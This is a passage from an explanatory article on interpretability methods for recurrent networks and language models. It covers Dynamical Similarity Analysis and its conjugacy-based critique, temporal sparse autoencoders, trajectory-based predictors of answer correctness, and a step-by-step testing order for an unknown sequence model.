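The only fixed point is at r = 0. Its Jacobian has eigenvalues 1 ± i, so disturbances there grow. From any other starting state, activity settles onto the circle of radius 1, where disturbances to the radius shrink at rate 2. An analyst who looked only at the fixed point would conclude that the dynamics are unstable, even though the network follows a stable path.

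The unvisited point is still informative in this case, because the imaginary part of its eigenvalues gives the correct speed of rotation. The same was true of the network that produced sine waves. But the penalised networks described earlier had unstable fixed points that did not seem to help hold their memories. To help tell these cases apart, an analyst can measure how close the activity comes to each fixed point and test whether the linear approximation there predicts the network's next steps along its real path. The analyst can also compute the Jacobian on the path itself.

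Ghalambor, Fakharian and colleagues (2024) object more generally that linear approximations around fixed points don't describe a network's dynamics as a whole. They use Dynamical Similarity Analysis instead.

### Comparing dynamics as well as shapes

Most methods for comparing two networks compare the arrangement of their states. An article on the Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* lists several, including representational similarity analysis and canonical correlation analysis. These methods can miss differences in dynamics. For example, if one network moves around a circle by 10 degrees per step and another by 30, their states still form the same shape.

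Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) to compare the rules of motion. Ostrow and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Record the activity of both networks over time.
2. Expand each state into a longer vector, for instance by adding delayed copies of the activity. In this larger space, a linear rule can approximate nonlinear dynamics better.
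3. For each network, fit the matrix A that best predicts the next vector from the current one.
4. Rotate or reflect one matrix until it matches the other as closely as possible. The remaining difference is the distance between the networks.

The distance is

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. For the two circular networks, the fitted matrices without any expansion are rotations by 10 and 30 degrees, and the distance is 0.49. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* gives a practical reason to measure both shape and dynamics. Four factors that affected how much trained networks differed in their dynamics did not constrain differences in shape in the same way.

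Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that the DSA distance can be large between systems that perform the same computation and small between systems that perform different ones. Two systems perform the same computation, on their definition, if the systems are conjugate, meaning that a relabelling of states turns one into the other. Running the first system for a step and then relabelling must give the same result as relabelling first and then running the second for a step. The relabelling may stretch the state space as well as rotate it, but DSA allows only rotations and reflections.

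A two-unit example shows the problem. Let the update matrices be

A₁ = (0.5, 0; 0, 0.9) and A₂ = (0.5, 2; 0, 0.9)

with rows separated by semicolons. Both have eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.9, and a shear of the state space turns one system into the other, so they are conjugate. Yet the distance between these matrices is at least 1.2, because no rotation can remove the large entry in A₂.

Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the comparison. The second system is non-normal and turns the state (0, 1) into (2, 0.9), more than doubling its length, while the first system shrinks every state. A noisy readout would perform differently on the two, so a researcher interested in amplification might want a measure that distinguishes them.

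The opposite error, treating different systems as the same, is more serious. Godara and colleagues give the example of Bernoulli shifts, the mathematical model of repeated coin tosses or dice rolls. Some of these systems aren't conjugate, yet even a perfect version of the matrix comparison cannot distinguish them. So a low score does not establish that two networks compute in the same way. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, which compares artificial networks with brain recordings, interprets lower scores as meaning that two systems are closer to being conjugate, an inference that Godara and colleagues reject.

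Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis, starts from a family of candidate relabellings. For each candidate, the researcher works out the corresponding matrix P for the measurements and computes how far PA₁ is from A₂P, relative to the size of P. The smallest result over the family is the score. Godara and colleagues tested the method on ten versions of the logistic map, a one-variable rule whose behaviour ranges from settling at a single point to chaos. When they distorted the state space of one copy of each map, the new method identified the matching pairs and DSA did not. But the family they searched contained the true relabelling, and for a large trained network nobody knows which family to search.

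*InputDSA*, another 2026 extension, separates the effect of inputs from the recurrent dynamics, since ordinary DSA may score two similar systems as different only because their inputs differ. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* shows that even shape measures that don't explicitly model time can compare noisy dynamics if they account for how activity fluctuates around its average path.

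### Sparse autoencoders and the order of words

A hidden state in a language model usually mixes many concepts. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts each state x into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the state:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The function σ sets weak features to zero, and training makes the rebuilt state x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers hope that each remaining feature stands for something a person can name. A typical setup has 16,000 features, with about 20 active for any token.

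Standard training computes errors and penalties separately for each token, then adds them up. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at every other, because adding separate penalties corresponds to multiplying separate probabilities, which is the definition of independence. The same assumption implies that the number of features needed to describe a state doesn't depend on its position in the text.

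Neither assumption held in the two language models tested. States varied along more dimensions later in a text than near the beginning. Up to 80% of a state's variance lay in directions already present in the preceding 500 tokens. In a model the size of Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 units, 500 random directions would capture only about 22%.

An autoencoder can make a smooth trajectory look like a series of jumps. This can happen when activity moves along a surface that has more dimensions than the autoencoder has active features, because neighbouring states must then use different sets of features.

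Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each state into two parts. An attention step predicts one part from earlier states, and an ordinary sparse code describes the rest. They trained it on a billion token states from Gemma-2-2B, and it explained 73–79% of the variance, about as much as the best standard autoencoders. The predictable part grouped the words of a story by event and separated users from assistants in conversations. Its similarity to the slowly changing half of the model's activity was 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.35–0.37 for standard autoencoders.

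Some of that smoothness comes from the design, since a weighted average of earlier states usually changes slowly whatever the text is about. An editing test is better evidence. The researchers gave the model a random walk through a small invented network of words, and the model learned from it which words were neighbours. They then replaced the representation of the last word with that of another word in the network. When they used the predictable part, the model's next-word predictions changed to match the network for four of nine target words. No other code they tried let them control the predictions in this way. The method also worked less well in a deeper layer of a Llama model, where the sparse part accounted for most of the description.

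Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the standard architecture and changed the training. They set aside 20% of the features as "high-level" and added a training term that favours similar values of these features at neighbouring tokens and different values across texts. In Gemma-2-2B the new autoencoder explained 75% of the variance, against 75–76% for standard ones. The largest jumps in its high-level features were about a third smaller than in the equivalent part of a standard autoencoder. Probes on its features were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a word came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech.

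The researchers also strengthened individual features while the model was generating text. High-level features changed the subject of the text with less loss of coherence than features from standard autoencoders, which, when they failed, typically made the model repeat a word. This shows that the features can affect the output, but not that how they change over time matters, because the researchers strengthened each feature throughout the text.

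The results also depend on the chosen timescale. In a smaller model, Pythia-160m, when Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy at identifying the source question rose by 11 percentage points and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10. The added term rewards slow features, so finding them is expected. It also stays the same if the two tokens in each pair are swapped, so it favours lasting information, such as the topic, over information about order.

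### Transformers can look back

In a recurrent network, the past can affect the future only through the present state. In an ordinary transformer, attention can also read the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. Attention compares the new token's vector with the keys and gives most weight to the values whose keys match best. Anderson (2026) notes in *The Geometry of Thought* that the computation therefore depends on the whole history, even though each observed hidden state is a single point.

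Suppose a text gives a password at token 10 and asks for it at token 500. The hidden states in between need not contain the password, since attention can retrieve it from storage when the question arrives. A probe that performs at chance on tokens 11 to 499 would therefore not show that the password was lost. Two texts might also produce the same final-layer vector at some token. The model would then give the same probabilities for the next word, but its predictions after that could differ because the two texts left different material in storage.

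The full state of a transformer is its stored vectors together with the latest token, so it grows with the text. It resembles the buffer that Elman wanted to avoid, and it too has a limited length. The model also encodes each token's position, so it can determine which of two events came first by comparing two stored entries, without needing a trajectory in any one vector.

Transformers have an advantage for experiments because they store the vectors of earlier tokens, whereas recurrent networks do not keep their earlier states. A researcher can edit the stored vectors, leave the current token's vector unchanged, and see whether the output changes.

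### Predicting answers from paths

Several studies from 2026 treat the hidden states at successive tokens as a path and use its shape to predict what the model will do. Besides the harm probes described above, the two main examples predict whether the model will be correct.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next. Their method, StALT, gives most weight to the layers that change the hidden state most and averages over the whole answer. It needs no labelled examples. In reasoning models, correct answers to maths problems tend to have higher StALT values.

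Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, use labelled answers to find eight directions along which the model's state moves differently during correct and incorrect reasoning. Within those directions, their method, TRACED, computes the straight-line distance from the first state to the last, divided by the number of tokens, and the average sharpness of the turns. Paths to correct answers tend to cover more straight-line distance per token and turn less sharply.

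Across four models and six sets of questions, TRACED had a higher AUROC in 21 of 24 cases than the better of two probes that read single states. But in ten of those 21, the lead was less than one percentage point. On the MATH problems with a Llama model, the scores were 63.63% and 63.62%. The largest gains were on other tasks, such as 83.0% against 75.9% on graduate-level science questions with a DeepSeek model.

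One early state can be informative. David's probe reached 84% after four tokens of reasoning. Much of this may come from recognizing hard problems. The model, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would score about 77%. Within the easy and hard groups, the probe scored 77% and 72%, so it also detected something besides whether a problem was easy or hard. Anderson tried to predict the final hidden state from the first state and the first step, and could decode the answer to 63.6% of held-out legal tasks, ten points above the baselines. In such cases, describing the whole path may add little to describing its beginning.

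Chrabąszcz and colleagues built a second predictor from the curve of their harm probe's output over a text, using features such as the curve's trend, variability and final value. They compared it with a probe that pools the whole text, not with one that reads a single state. Across 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, the curve helped most where the pooled probe was weak, adding 21.7 points on average in the 34 cases where that probe scored below 70%.

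Some of that gain may come from correcting a badly calibrated probe. For one Gemma model on an unfamiliar dataset, the pooled probe scored 30.7% and using the curve raised this to 80.2%. But a score of 30.7% means the probe ranked most pairs backwards, so reversing it would give 69.3%. The most useful features for harmfulness mainly described where the curve ended, whereas those for maths errors described how much it fluctuated. The maths result is better evidence that the course of the activity contains extra information.

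Response length could plausibly explain why StALT predicts correctness, because reasoning models tend to write more when they get a problem wrong. Furuya and Tanimura tested this by using the number of tokens as a predictor. Across five reasoning models and two sets of maths problems, token count predicted correctness better than StALT in six of ten cases, equally well in two and worse in two. StALT isn't only a measure of length, though, since for one model it still predicted correctness among answers of similar length.

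Response length also directly affects TRACED. Jiang and colleagues found that the distance travelled in incorrect reasoning grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, so an incorrect answer that is four times as long has about half the distance per token. Their method performed about equally well on problems that needed few, several or many reasoning steps, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but grouping problems this way doesn't hold response length constant. The main comparisons by Chrabąszcz and colleagues don't include a predictor based on length alone.

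In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) had GPT-2-medium write exactly 256 tokens for each text. A combined measure of slow correlations and changing synchrony was higher when the model explained or reasoned than when it repeated a phrase or wrote near-random text. Length can't explain this result, but a single network state would probably also distinguish texts this different.

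Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, fitted a straight line to the hidden states of three successive words and measured how far the next state fell from it. People read words more slowly when this distance was large, even after allowing for how unexpected the word was. They read faster when the hidden state moved further, so the direction of the path mattered separately from the size of the movement. The effect of distance from the line was small, under 1% of reading time for otherwise unsurprising words, and it concerns human readers, not the model's output.

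None of these studies changes the path while holding the endpoint fixed. Furuya and Tanimura come closest to a causal analysis of StALT, which rose when they switched on a model's reasoning mode and fell as they trained the model on worked solutions. But these changes alter the model or its task along with the path. Jiang and colleagues trained small models with a reward for the path shape TRACED favours as well as for correct answers. Accuracy on grade-school maths was 44.0%, compared with 39.7% under the ordinary reward, but the extra reward could have helped by making answers shorter or more direct. These studies support using paths as predictors, but they don't show whether the models use the paths.

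### An order of tests for an unknown model

Suppose a researcher receives a model that reads a series of sensor measurements. It should raise an alarm if the pressure falls before the temperature rises, but not if it falls afterwards. The model is right 98% of the time, and the researcher wants to know how it keeps track of the order. It makes sense to start with the easiest tests, because their results determine which of the others are worth running.

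1. **List what can carry information forward.** In a recurrent network this means the activity of every unit and any slow variables, such as fatigue. In a transformer it includes the stored keys and values, and in a looped model it may include a separate set for each loop.

2. **Look for shortcuts.** If alarms are more common in long series, length alone will predict the answer. The researcher should measure how well it does so and then balance the test data until it no longer helps.

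3. **Probe the state that produces the output.** The alarm is computed from this state, so the state must contain the answer in some form. If a linear probe scores only 60%, the probe is too simple or the recording is incomplete. Such a result is no evidence that the path carries the message.

4. **Work backwards in time.** Fit a probe at each earlier step, test it at the other steps, and use the same runs throughout. If a probe fitted just after the second event works until the end, the model has converted the order into a stable code. If each probe works only near its own step, the code is moving. In a transformer, the order may not be decodable from the latest token until the alarm is due, because the model can leave both events in storage and compare them at the end.

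5. **Test the whole path.** Give a decoder every step in order, and compare it with the best single-step decoder. If the two are equally accurate, there is no reason yet to suppose that the path adds anything. If the whole path does better, shuffle the steps within each run and allow for the benefit of averaging out noise.

6. **Let the activity run.** In a recurrent or looped model, hold the input constant and see whether the state settles, cycles or drifts. Then search for fixed and slow points, starting from states the model visits, and check how close its normal activity comes to each.

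7. **Change the activity.** Copy the suspected code from a run with the opposite order and see whether the alarm changes. Include directions with little variance, since small activity can have a large effect. In a transformer, also exchange the stored vectors of the two events without touching the latest token. To test the path itself in a recurrent network, change the earlier states and restore the full endpoint. The alarm will change only if something outside that endpoint kept a record of the path.

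8. **Repeat the tests on other copies.** If several training runs are available, give each model the same inputs and compare both the shapes and the dynamics of their activity. Where the copies differ, repeat the interventions in each one, because a mechanism found in one copy may be absent from the next.
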